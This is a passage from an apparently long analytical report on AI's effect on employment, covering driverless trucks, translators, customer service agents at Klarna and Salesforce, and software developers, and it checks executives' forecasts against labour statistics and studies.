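After that point, growing demand for rides on those routes creates work for remote assistants, cleaners and mechanics instead of drivers, though probably much less work per ride. Waymo's staff give remote help about four times per 100 rides. If each case takes three minutes, 100 rides require 12 minutes of remote help, while human drivers giving two rides an hour would need 50 hours. Even if the assistants spent ten times as long waiting for calls as answering them, they would work less than a twentieth of the drivers' hours. Cleaning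 and charging would add more hours.

Driverless vehicles therefore replace drivers one place and route at a time. Each driverless ride does all of a driver's work for that trip, but drivers elsewhere are unaffected. The pace depends mostly on how fast companies can build vehicles and get permission to use them. Aurora's manufacturing partner Roush hopes to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). If each truck ran day and night and did the work of three people, a year's production would replace 3,000 drivers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers* page projected about 241,200 openings a year for truckers between 2022 and 2032, mostly to replace people who retire or change occupation. Carriers could therefore absorb a year's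 production by hiring about 1 per cent fewer people that year, without dismissing anyone. Production would have to grow many times over before current truckers were at much risk.

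## Translators and interpreters

Translation software spreads much faster than driverless trucks, which a haulage company has to buy and get permission to run, one route at a time. Anyone with an internet connection could use Google Translate when it launched in 2006, and each later improvement reached all users at once. Translators, who work with written text, have therefore faced capable machines for longer than most office workers. Interpreters, who work with speech, belong to the same occupation in US statistics.

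### What forecasters expected

In 2013, Frey and Osborne's classifier put the probability of automation at 0.38 for interpreters and translators and 0.67 for bus drivers. Data on use of the Copilot chatbot reversed that order. Interpreters and translators have the highest AI applicability score, 0.49, of the 70 occupations that Broady and colleagues compared, because people already use Copilot for nearly all of the job's activities.

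In a more specific technical forecast, 352 AI experts surveyed by the University of Oxford expected machines to translate better than amateur bilinguals within seven years, according to The Linguist (2017). They were right about widely spoken languages. Even the Chartered Institute of Linguists, a British professional body with reason to play down the technology, accepts that it has improved faster than expected. In *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (2026), the institute told members that their usual message about AI doing badly in non-European languages is probably out of date for a growing number of those languages.

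Forecasts about jobs differed more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in projections cited by *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), expected demand for translators to grow rapidly through 2029, partly because of the limits of the software. People in the industry had speculated since 2006 that machines would replace them. They rarely gave a date, so nobody can score their predictions properly, but Michigan Public (2024) reported in June that "the great AI massacre of translator jobs has not arrived".

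### Google Translate and US employment

The number of US translators rose steeply until about 2010 and then almost stopped growing, according to *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a Financial Times newsletter from June 2026. Translators' pay relative to the average for all workers peaked at about the same time. Google Translate may have contributed, since its phone app came out in 2010, but the United States was also recovering from a deep recession, and a national trend can't separate the two effects.

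Llanos-Paredes and Frey (the Frey of the 2013 forecast) compared places instead. They measured local interest in Google Translate across 695 US labour markets and found that translator employment did worse after 2010 where interest was higher. Cause and effect could run the other way, for example if people turn to Google because their area has few translators. The result held when the researchers addressed this with an instrumental variable, which is something that affects how much an area uses machine translation but has no other influence on translators' jobs. It also held up in placebo tests, which repeat the calculation where machine translation should make no difference, to see whether the method finds an effect anyway.

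Frey estimates that about 28,000 more translator jobs would have been created between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. The figure measures slower growth, not a fall in employment. Suppose a city had 100 translators in 2010 and 120 in 2023, but would have had 150 without machine translation. By this method it lost 30 jobs, although employment rose by a fifth and perhaps nobody was dismissed. The people who lost out were those who would otherwise have entered the profession.

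The study may well underestimate the effect because it compares places with high and low use of machine translation, and translators can work for clients anywhere. If a company in Chicago switches to Google Translate, the translator who loses the work may live in Texas. Llanos-Paredes and Frey also found that employers in areas with more machine translation asked less often for each of the five foreign languages the study examined, including Spanish and Chinese, so the effect extends beyond translators.

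More recent figures from Broady and colleagues show 9 per cent fewer interpreters and translators in 2024 than in 2019. That fall alone is weak evidence about AI, because 23 of the other 69 occupations in their comparison shrank by more, many of them manual jobs that a chatbot cannot do. The evidence is stronger when combined with translators' average pay, which rose by 14 per cent while consumer prices rose by about 23 per cent, a fall of roughly 7 per cent in real terms. If employment had fallen because too few people wanted the work, employers would have had to pay more. Halfway through the period for which the Bureau had forecast rapid growth, employment was down.

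According to the Financial Times, translators' share of US employment was almost 20 per cent below its peak by mid-2026, and their typical pay had fallen below the average for all workers for the first time. The number of translators has fallen by less than their share, because total employment has grown.

These counts probably understate the fall in the number of translators, because they include interpreters. If half the people counted in 2019 were interpreters and their number did not change, a 9 per cent fall overall means an 18 per cent fall among translators.

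### Freelancers' work and income

The US figures also leave out freelancers, who do much of the work in this industry. When a machine takes over, freelancers get less work or lower pay instead of being laid off.

Google's translations became much better when it switched to neural networks in 2016 and 2017. In *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?*, Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal examined what happened next on a large freelancing platform. The number of translation jobs dropped considerably in the languages that the new system covered, and it dropped more for standardised texts than for creative ones.

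*AI and Jobs* (2023) studied ChatGPT in a similar way. In a sample of 2,276 freelancers, it matched translators with people in construction design, whose work a chatbot was much less able to do. After ChatGPT's release, the number of translation jobs each translator accepted fell by 9 per cent relative to the comparison group. Translation also made up a smaller share of the jobs they took, so some were moving into other work.

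The Oxford Internet Institute's index of online work, which the Financial Times cites, shows a much larger fall of almost 50 per cent in new translation projects on the main marketplaces in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. The index covers a longer period and has no comparison group, so it also includes any general decline in online freelancing. It also measures total projects, while the 9 per cent figure measures jobs per person. If some translators leave a platform, those who stay share the remaining projects, so jobs per person fall by less than the total. The true effect of ChatGPT on freelance translation probably lies between 9 and 50 per cent.

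In Europe, ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025) surveyed 654 freelancers and 179 language companies. Only 57 per cent of the freelancers said they earned enough from their work. Half of the companies reported lower revenue in 2024, by 19 per cent on average, while 18 per cent reported higher revenue, by 16 per cent on average. If revenue at the rest did not change, the average company's revenue fell by 6 to 7 per cent. ELIS Research warns that the answers reflect people's mood as well as the facts, and that they come mostly from small businesses. Revenue at the larger international companies was roughly unchanged.

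For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in late 2025 and compared their answers with those from other surveys, including the European one.

| Survey | Plans to leave or stay |
|---|---|
| France, 2022 | 9% considering a change of career |
| Europe, 2025 | 23% of freelancers considering giving up freelance work |
| United Kingdom, published 2025 | 66% expect to stay at least five more years |
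| Quebec, late 2025 | 29% thinking of leaving because of AI, 18% undecided |

The rows don't form a trend, because the surveys used different questions and different respondents. The Quebec sample is also small. Only 197 of the association's approximately 2,750 members answered this question, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. But employees in Canada also have reason to worry, because the federal Translation Bureau, the country's main employer of translators, plans to cut its workforce by a quarter by 2030.

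### Correcting the machine

Many translators who still have work now do *post-editing*, in which an agency pays them to correct a machine translation. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English into Czech, told the Financial Times that one big agency used to offer $5 per minute of video and now pays $1.50 for post-editing. To earn the same per hour, he would have to work 3.3 times as fast. Another translator, who works on legal, financial and academic texts, said agencies in her field had cut their rates per word by about half.

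Translators probably cannot work that much faster without letting errors through. A careful post-editor has to read the original and the machine's version together and question both. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English, finds this two or three times harder than translating. These accounts come from only a few people, and people with a grievance are easier to find, but the surveys also found dissatisfaction with post-editing. In the British survey, translators who did more of it thought their pay less fair. In the French survey, 57 per cent refused such work because it was dull or paid too little.

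Translators don't object to the software itself. In the European survey, 69 per cent of freelancers used machine translation on their own initiative, up from 58 per cent a year earlier. A translator who does this at her usual rate benefits from the time saved, but when an agency supplies the machine's draft and cuts the rate, the agency or its client gets the benefit. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) likewise attributes the harm less to the technology than to how companies fit it into the work, especially on platforms that impose post-editing and also assign and evaluate jobs automatically.

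Autor and Thompson's theory that pay falls when machines take over a job's expert tasks partly fits what has happened to translators. Experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse post-editing and that less skilled people are taking their place. But the theory also predicts that employment will rise, as it did for inventory clerks, and translators' employment has fallen. One reason may be that the remaining task, checking the machine's output, is optional. The newsletter reports that more companies are satisfied with the raw output and are starting to drop the human check.

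### Work that has held up better

Translation is made up of many markets. Timothy Lee's 2023 article *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* describes a translator who specialises in outdoor sports and knows what mountain bikers call the parts of a bicycle. Translating a video game requires knowing the gaming culture of the country where it will be sold. Chatbots' vocabulary has improved a good deal since 2023, so this kind of knowledge protects translators less than it did.

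Legal translation is better protected because some courts and government agencies require an expert human translator to sign off a document, which makes the signature a bottleneck task. Chemjobber (2023), a blog about chemists' jobs, quotes Lee's account of this and adds an example. Machine translation of a Chinese patent gave the blogger most of what was needed, but only a character-by-character search revealed the key detail. The blogger also notes that translators' wages had been stagnant for a decade, despite plentiful work.

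The risk that an error in a medical text could injure a patient should protect medical translators' jobs too, but only if buyers recognize that risk. Buyers who can't read the target language will have trouble spotting mistakes in a fluent translation.

The evidence on literary and other creative work conflicts. The platform study found that creative jobs suffered less, and Bowker and Rodrigues report that the 2026 European survey found business picking up in entertainment, arts and culture. But subtitling, which is also creative work, has had some of the deepest cuts in rates. *Working Conditions of Audiovisual Translators in Europe* (2026) found that experience has only a limited connection with income among subtitling and dubbing translators.

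According to ELIS Research, interpreters are doing better than translators, though their earnings have suffered too. It also cites market research showing that companies focused on spoken services did much better in 2024 than text translation companies. An interpreter in a hospital or police station must get it right the first time, while working with people who interrupt each other and can't check what she says. CIOL says AI is far from reliable enough for this. The institute represents interpreters, but its view carries some weight because it has been frank about written translation.

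### Why translators did worse than radiologists

A translation agency can put a washing-machine manual into a general translation program and email the finished text to the client. The same program can also translate a contract. Radiology software, by contrast, usually gives a hospital only part of what a radiologist would report on a chest X-ray.

Someone has to approve a translated manual, but no general rule requires that person to be qualified. Quebec reserves the title "certified translator" for qualified people, but a client who doesn't need the title can use any person or software. By contrast, US payment rules reserve the final read of an X-ray for a physician.

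Mistakes also differ in their consequences. A missed tumour can kill someone and lead to a lawsuit, whereas a clumsy sentence in a manual annoys a customer, which many manufacturers will accept for a large saving. Buyers of translation can therefore choose merely adequate quality, and for some texts they did so well before the machines were as good as professionals.

Radiologists also have more other work to fall back on than translators do. Reading images is a minority of a hospital radiologist's work. Translators research terms and deal with clients, but most of what a client pays for is the text. Few people can become radiologists, but anyone who knows two languages can offer to post-edit from anywhere in the world, so an agency that halves its rates can usually find someone to accept them.

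### More translation, fewer translators

Cheaper translation has greatly increased how much people translate. *The 2020s Political Economy of Machine Translation* (2020) reports that US exports through eBay to Spanish-speaking Latin America rose by 17 to 21 per cent after the site introduced machine translation in 2014. But few sellers would have paid a person to translate a listing for a second-hand camera, so machines did the extra translation and it created no work for translators.

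The US translation industry's revenue fell by about 6 per cent in real terms between 2012 and 2021. Frey reports that it grew from $33.5 billion to $37 billion in nominal terms, or by about 10 per cent, but consumer prices rose by about 18 per cent. The number of words translated could still have grown a lot, because the price per word was falling.

The best-known evidence that translators were safe comes from *Not lost in translation*, an OECD paper on online job advertisements in ten countries. Using the paper's data, Lightcast's *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) announced that translation apps had not reduced vacancies for language professionals. The advertisements date from 2015 to 2019, so they cannot show any effect of ChatGPT, which was released five months before Lightcast's announcement. They also reflect demand from employers, while the early losses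 were among freelancers.

Some newer evidence is more positive. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* describes technology-related employment in the language industry as quite healthy, and CIOL lists growing roles for linguists in cultural advice, localisation (adapting a product for another country) and managing the risks of AI translation. Nearly a third of CIOL members polled were optimistic about 2026. Official statistics may count people in these roles under other occupations, so some of the fall in the number of translators could be due to changed job titles, though probably not much of it. A quarter of the companies in the 2025 European survey expected to recruit for AI roles that year, but 39 per cent had fewer staff than the year before and only 11 per cent had more.

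## Customer service agents

Customer service, like translation, is mostly language work, and the law rarely requires a qualification to do it. Hinton, who has revised his forecast for radiologists, still expects AI to replace the people who answer calls about bills. The Swedish payments firm Klarna and the US software firm Salesforce have announced that AI already does the work of hundreds or thousands of service staff. Newspapers later reported that Klarna had changed its mind.

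### Klarna's 700 agents

In February 2024 Klarna, which lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, announced that a chatbot it had built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. OpenAI reported that the chatbot had 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's service chats. Customers were about as satisfied with it as with human agents, made 25 per cent fewer repeat inquiries and finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected it to add $40 million to profit that year. Shares in Teleperformance, a large call-centre operator, fell steeply on the news, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025).

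The 700 agents worked for outside companies, not for Klarna. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, explained that Klarna buys customer service from these companies and that it had needed about 3,000 of their agents but now needed a little over 2,000. The $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for these suppliers and what it now expected to pay them. Its later stock-market filing put the 2024 saving at $39 million, which The Information called "pitifully small".

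It is unclear what happened to the agents. Later in 2024 Klarna said that it had cut hundreds of jobs, according to the Irish Examiner's *Swedish 'buy now pay later' firm Klarna says AI chatbots led to layoffs*. The trade publication CX Dive reports that Siemiatkowski has since said that nobody lost a job, because the agents' employers moved them to other clients. Even if he is right, these moves could have let the employers fill the other clients' vacancies without hiring anyone new.

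The figure of 700 also depends on how many conversations count as one agent's work, which was about 3,300 in the first month. An agent who spent 11 minutes on each, one at a time, would need 600 hours to handle that many, so either agents were handling about four chats at once or the chatbot's conversations were easier than theirs. Kantrowitz (2025) reports in *Klarna CEO* that by May 2025 the chatbot was handling 1.3 million "errands" a month, which Siemiatkowski equated to the work of about 800 people, or about 1,600 errands each. At the first month's rate, 1.3 million would have been the work of fewer than 400 people. The difference may be because an errand can take more than one conversation, or because the chatbot had taken on harder questions.

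### What Klarna changed in 2025

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that focusing too much on cost had led to "lower quality", and that customers should always be able to reach a person. Many news reports described a retreat from AI, including *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025). The Star described the hiring as a pilot with only two agents, who logged in remotely in what Siemiatkowski called an "Uber type of setup". He hoped that such agents would eventually replace the few thousand that Klarna still hired through suppliers, so he was planning to exchange one group of human agents for another. He also expected Klarna's own workforce to keep shrinking as people left.

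Meanwhile the chatbot took on more work. In the third quarter of 2025 Klarna said it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, CX Dive reports. Klarna's quarterly spending on customer service and operations still rose by 19 per cent in a year, from $42 million to $50 million. The number of users grew by 32 per cent, so spending per user fell by about a tenth. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna had "overpivoted" to saving money. She added that it did so while preparing to go public.

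In 2026, Klarna's chatbot answers the easy questions, and the company recruits some of its customers as freelance agents to help people who want a human. Siemiatkowski expects human service to become a "VIP experience", much as handmade furniture became a luxury once factories made cheap furniture. Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports that revenue rose by 27 per cent and operating costs by 16 per cent, and partly attributes the difference to AI.

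CX Dive also reports that Klarna used AI to shrink its own workforce from 7,000 to 3,000. Kantrowitz puts the workforce at 5,527 in December 2022, when ChatGPT was about a month old. If the two counts use the same definition, more than a third of the fall happened before AI could have had any effect. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna laid off about 800 people in 2022 because investors' mood had changed.

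Some of his forecasts are specific enough to score.

| Forecast | Deadline | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Siemiatkowski, 2024: the chatbot will save $40 million | End of 2024 | Right, by Klarna's own count |
| Siemiatkowski, May 2025: Klarna's workforce will fall from 3,000 to about 2,500 | May 2026 | Probably missed, since CX Dive still gave 3,000 in 2026 |
| Siemiatkowski, 2026: Klarna's workforce will be under 2,000 | 2030 | Undecided |
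| Hinton: AI will replace people who answer billing calls | None | Cannot be scored |

The 2030 forecast is much more cautious than the previous one. Siemiatkowski had said that 20 per cent of staff leave each year. At that rate, a company of 3,000 that replaced nobody would have fewer than 2,000 employees within two years.

In late 2024 he had an AI-generated double present Klarna's results to prove that AI could ultimately replace all jobs, according to Fortune (2024). He has also said that AI can already do every job that people do, which is hard to reconcile with Klarna's few thousand human agents. He admitted to Kantrowitz that he tends to predict that things will happen in three months "when it probably will take three years".

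### Salesforce's 4,000 support jobs

Salesforce sells the AI that it used to shrink its own support team, so its account of the results also promotes its product. In early 2025 it put the product, Agentforce, on its help website. That summer its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that he had cut support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads" (Mitchell, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*). By then AI and human agents had each handled about 1.5 million customer conversations, with nearly identical satisfaction scores.

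In a softer statement, the company said that support cases had declined, that it no longer needed to "actively backfill" the jobs of support engineers who left, and that it had moved hundreds of employees to other work (UC Today's *AI Agents Slash 4,000 Salesforce Jobs*). Salesforce has since attributed the smaller team to attrition and redeployment, and says that it hired thousands of people elsewhere. If it redeployed only hundreds, at least 3,000 people, a third of the original team, must have left the company. That many might resign over two or three years, but it would be surprising within a few months, and Benioff did not say when the team had 9,000 people.

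Salesforce's support costs fell by much less than its number of support staff. Shein (2025) reports in *Salesforce ‘Needs Less Heads,’ So It Cut 4,000 Jobs* that Benioff put the fall in support costs since the start of 2025 at 17 per cent. The number of support staff had fallen by 44 per cent. Perhaps many of the cuts came late in the period or before it began, or the people who left earned less than those who stayed. Running the AI also costs money. The 17 per cent is probably the more useful figure for an employer who hopes to copy Salesforce.

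Salesforce's article also says that Klarna replaced 700 employees in 2023 and hired humans again less than a year later. But Klarna's announcement came in 2024, the agents worked for other companies, and Klarna kept using the chatbot for the same work.

### Which questions AI resolves

AI does best with short, common questions that have a definite answer in the company's records, such as whether a payment has arrived, where an order is or how to reset a password. Leggett says much of what customers ask is of this kind. AI can handle more kinds of questions as the software improves. At launch, Klarna's chatbot could not tell people why the company had turned them down for a service, but a year later it could. Human agents get the unusual problems and the calls that HR Dive describes as needing expertise and empathy.

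Some companies use AI mostly to help human agents. At PenFed, a US credit union, it transcribes each call and drafts a summary, which a human approves before it goes on file. This halved the work after each call but shortened the handling of the call itself by only 10 per cent. A provider of college savings plans goes much further, letting AI handle three-quarters of its calls during business hours and all of them at night. Both examples come from CXM's *Salesforce’s AI Agents Now Handle Double the Volume of Its Human Ones*, which covers a Salesforce earnings call, so they are presumably among the more successful.

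Salesforce says that its AI resolves 63 per cent of the questions it receives. Such rates can mislead, partly because a customer who gives up can look the same in the records as one who got an answer. Klarna's fall in repeat inquiries is better evidence, because customers who get a wrong answer often ask again, but it also misses those who gave up for good.

Even an accurate resolution rate exaggerates how much labour AI saves if AI resolves the quicker questions. Suppose a company gets 100 questions, of which 63 are easy and take an agent 4 minutes each, and 37 are hard and take 15 minutes each. If AI resolves all the easy ones, it handles 63 per cent of the questions but only 31 per cent of the work. Klarna's figures show a similar difference. Its chatbot took over two-thirds of the chats, but Klarna equated the chatbot's work to that of 700 agents, 23 per cent of the 3,000 the company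 had been using. Some of that difference may arise because a count of chats leaves out phone calls and emails.

For the same reason, equal satisfaction scores are weaker evidence than they appear. If AI answers the easy questions and people get the hard ones, customers should be happier with AI, so equal scores may mean that AI does worse than a person would on the same questions. The comparison between 2 minutes and 11 has the same problem.

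Salesforce's figures suggest that demand for customer service may grow more than Hinton expects. By spring 2026 its AI had handled 4 million inquiries and was handling twice as many as people were. If that ratio held throughout the roughly eight months after Benioff's interview, AI handled about 2.5 million conversations and people handled 1.25 million. The monthly number handled by people would then have fallen only slightly, from about 167,000 to 156,000, while the number handled by AI would have nearly doubled. Perhaps some customers who would never have waited for an agent were willing to type a question. This inference is rough, because the later total includes a phone line and the periods may not match exactly. If it is right, the extra questions also create some work for people, since AI fails to resolve about a third of the inquiries it receives.

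### AI as an assistant to agents

In the best-known study of AI in customer service, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond examined a tool that suggested replies to human agents during chats with customers. The chatbots at Klarna and Salesforce, by contrast, talk to customers directly. The study covered 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who worked for a software company. The company introduced the tool to different agents at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with those still waiting. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because managers may have given the tool first to teams that were about to improve anyway.

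SIEPR reports that agents with the tool resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average. The gain was 30 per cent for novices and less skilled agents. The most skilled agents did not get faster overall, and the quality of their answers fell slightly. They may have learned little from suggestions that resembled what they already wrote, and some may have accepted replies worse than their own.

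Employers may hire fewer novices even when the tool helps novices most, because fewer novices can then do the same work. Suppose a support centre has to resolve 270 issues an hour, and has 70 experienced agents who resolve three an hour each and 30 novices who resolve two. If the tool raises the novices' rate to 2.6 and leaves the others' unchanged, the centre needs only about 23 novices. Call centres lose staff all the time, so a manager can make that reduction by leaving vacancies open, and the people who would have filled them are nearly all beginners. If customers sent in 7 per cent more issues, the centre would need all 30 novices again.

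The manager could instead keep novices and let experienced agents go. Before the tool, a novice did two-thirds as much work as an experienced agent, and with it she does 87 per cent as much. The centre would therefore save money if she earns much less than 87 per cent of an experienced agent's pay. Autor and Thompson's theory also suggests this outcome, because the tool supplies some of the expertise.

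US data so far fit the first story better, because employment has fallen among young customer service workers but held steady or grown among older ones. Chatbots that answer customers directly may have contributed, because they take over the simple questions that new agents normally start with.

### Employment in the United States and abroad

According to Broady and colleagues, the United States had about three million customer service representatives in 2019 and roughly 200,000 (7 per cent) fewer in 2024. Average pay rose by 22 per cent, about as much as consumer prices. Frey and Osborne had given the occupation a 0.55 probability of automation. Other occupations that deal with the public by phone had mixed results.

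| US occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Employment, 2019–2024 | Average pay, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | 0.97 | −17% | +13% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | 0.61 | +3% | +8% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | −7% | +22% |
| Emergency call handlers and dispatchers | 0.49 | +6% | +24% |

Generative AI can explain little of the 7 per cent fall, because even Klarna, one of the first companies to try it, launched its chatbot only in early 2024. Websites, apps and automated phone menus had been handling simple requests for years, and companies had been sending the work abroad. A fall of 1.4 per cent a year is also slow compared with Salesforce's cut of 44 per cent. But chatbots have improved a great deal since 2024, so the decline up to that year is weak evidence of the pace afterwards.

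US statistics also miss many of the people most at risk. American and European companies buy much of their customer service from contractors in countries such as the Philippines and India. When a client needs 700 fewer agents, as Klarna did, the reduction doesn't show up in the client's headcount or, if the agents work abroad, in its home country's employment figures. A contractor can move those agents to other clients that are growing, at least for a while, but not if many clients install chatbots at about the same time.

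### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The most widely quoted count of layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. It counts the job cuts that US-based employers announce and sorts them by stated reason. Broady and colleagues cite its totals for all causes, with 83,387 cuts in April 2026 and 300,749 in the first four months of the year. The four-month total was half that of the same period in 2025. SIEPR cites a June press report that AI had by then become the most common stated reason.

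An announced cut may take months to happen, or never happen. The count of announced cuts is also a poor guide to customer service jobs, because companies can reduce them without announcing layoffs, by using fewer contract agents or leaving vacancies unfilled. In February 2026 the clothing chain H&M announced that it would lay off 181 people at a customer service centre in Chicago. It did not mention AI, so a count based on stated reasons would leave these jobs out of the AI total even if a chatbot had taken over the calls.

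When a company cuts jobs "because of AI", it can also mean that it needs the money for AI. Challenger's report for April suggested that technology companies were moving funding from jobs to AI even where AI was not doing the work. Oracle, for example, began layoffs in March 2026 that could affect 20,000 to 30,000 of its 162,000 employees, while it spent more on data centres. People may lose their jobs this way even if no software can do their work, so such layoffs do not show that AI can replace their occupations.

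Employers have reasons to exaggerate AI's effect on jobs. Klarna was preparing to sell shares when it made its boldest claims, and Salesforce had a product to promote. Others would rather attribute layoffs to AI than admit they over-hired. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has accused technology companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs, and the investor Marc Andreessen called AI the "silver bullet excuse" for companies that he considers 75 per cent overstaffed. Their claims are not conclusive either, because both men profit from AI and don't want the public to blame it for unemployment.

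Other employers have reasons not to publicize replacing agents with AI. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, recalled that people were angry about the company's claim that its AI assistant did the work of 700 agents, and he now stresses that nobody lost a job. According to SIEPR, human resources executives say they see AI's effects more in merged roles and forgone hiring than in dismissals.

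Surveys of companies find that AI has had small effects. In US Census Bureau data, 5 per cent of firms report that AI has affected employment, with as many reporting gains as losses. This figure counts every firm equally, so a 4,000-job cut at Salesforce would count the same as a cut at a shop with five employees. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 80 per cent of executives said that their AI investments had not yet changed their headcount or improved productivity.

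Some companies that cut staff because they expected savings may have to hire again. In an IBM survey that both Ivanova and Kantrowitz cite, only one in four AI projects had delivered the return the company expected. Klarna is the usual example of rehiring, but its pilot began with two people. Its case is much stronger evidence that a company can cut service too far than that AI failed at the work it kept doing.

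## Software developers

Most of the executives who predict that AI will replace programmers employ programmers, so they know the job much better than Hinton knew radiology. They were right that AI would write most of the code at some companies, though it took longer than they said. The job losses they predicted have not followed, as the United States had more software developers in 2025 than in 2021, and vacancies have risen since early 2025.

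### What executives predicted

US statistics separate *computer programmers*, who mostly write and fix code to someone else's design, from *software developers*, who also work out what a program should do and how to build it. In 2013, Frey and Osborne's classifier gave programmers a 0.48 probability of automation and developers of applications 0.04.

Emad Mostaque, who then ran the image-generation company Stability AI, said in 2023 that there would be no programmers in five years. In June 2024, Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, told staff that most developers might not be coding in 24 months, "or some amount of time". Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2025 that Meta would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer.

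The most quoted forecast is Amodei's, from the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (10 March 2025). He expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of the code in three to six months, and thought it might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the main design decisions and judge whether the result was secure. As long as they had such tasks, he expected AI to make them more productive. He thought AI would eventually take over those tasks too, but he gave no date, so that prediction can't be scored.

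Fortune (2025) wrote that this prediction could mean the loss of thousands of jobs, and noted that technology leaders disagreed about the timing. That month, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said AI would write more like 20 to 30 per cent of code.

Amodei did not say whose code he meant. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research assumed he meant Anthropic's own, the most generous reading, and still doubted that AI's share had reached 90 per cent seven months later. Fortune (2026) considered the prediction largely true of Anthropic by January 2026, mainly because the company said that its Claude model had written almost all of a new product, Claude Cowork. One product is weak evidence about a whole company's code. Fortune put AI's share at 20 to 40 per cent in most other businesses.

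| Forecast | Deadline | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostaque, 2023: no programmers | 2028 | Undecided, far off course |
| Garman, 2024: most developers might not be coding | About mid-2026 | True at some companies, too hedged to score |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025: AI can work as a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | Partly right: AI could write much of the code but not do the whole job |
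| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed, then came true at some companies |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Missed for the industry as a whole |
| Krishna, March 2025: 20–30% | None | Near the usual share in January 2026, much too low for the leaders |

### The share of code AI writes

Companies measure the share of their code written by AI in different ways, so their figures are hard to compare. Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI wrote as much as 30 per cent of the company's code, and Google's chief executive put its share above 30 per cent that year, according to articles cited in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026).

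*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure from a mid-sized software company studied for more than two years. The company labelled very few of its *pull requests* (sets of changes that a developer proposes adding to a program) as AI-authored before mid-2025, but about 90 per cent by April 2026. The company is unusually keen on AI and doesn't limit what developers spend on it, so most companies are probably well behind.

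The figures for public code are far lower. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17 per cent of recent pull requests in AI developers' public projects. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code accounted for about 4 per cent of the changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Both figures are minimums for AI as a whole, because many developers leave no record that they used AI and the second figure covers only one product.

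The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of the share of work it does, even when the figure is accurate. Suppose a developer spends a third of her week writing code, and AI writes 90 per cent of it instantly. That frees 30 per cent of her week, so her output can rise by at most 43 per cent.

### More checking, less writing

A developer using an AI agent, a program that can edit files and run tests by itself, first describes the change she wants. The agent writes the code, and she tests it, reads it and asks for corrections. Some developers told METR that they work on an unrelated task while they wait for the agent.

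A colleague normally reviews a developer's code change before it goes in, and this review has become a bottleneck. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company coped mostly by having AI review the code as well.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
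| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The company did not have to undo changes more often than before, which is mildly reassuring, but a poor design can take years to cause trouble. AI reviewers cannot yet fully replace people. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, developers adopt a larger share of suggestions from human reviewers than from AI reviewers, and the AI suggestions they do adopt add more code and complexity than the human ones.

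Human review is also getting rarer in AI developers' public projects. In the most automated group, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* calls "fleet operators", humans review fewer than 30 per cent of pull requests. Among everyone else, AI users get less review than non-users, but the difference disappears after weighting by contributor.

### Trials of developers with and without AI

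In the best-known experiment, AI slowed developers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) describes a trial with 16 developers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether AI was allowed on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's models of early 2025.

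Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of the time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent. Economists and machine-learning experts who had read about the study's design forecast savings of almost 40 per cent.

The sample is small, and the true slowdown could be anywhere from 2 to 39 per cent. The setting was also hard for AI, because the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers already knew them very well. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for other work or later models.

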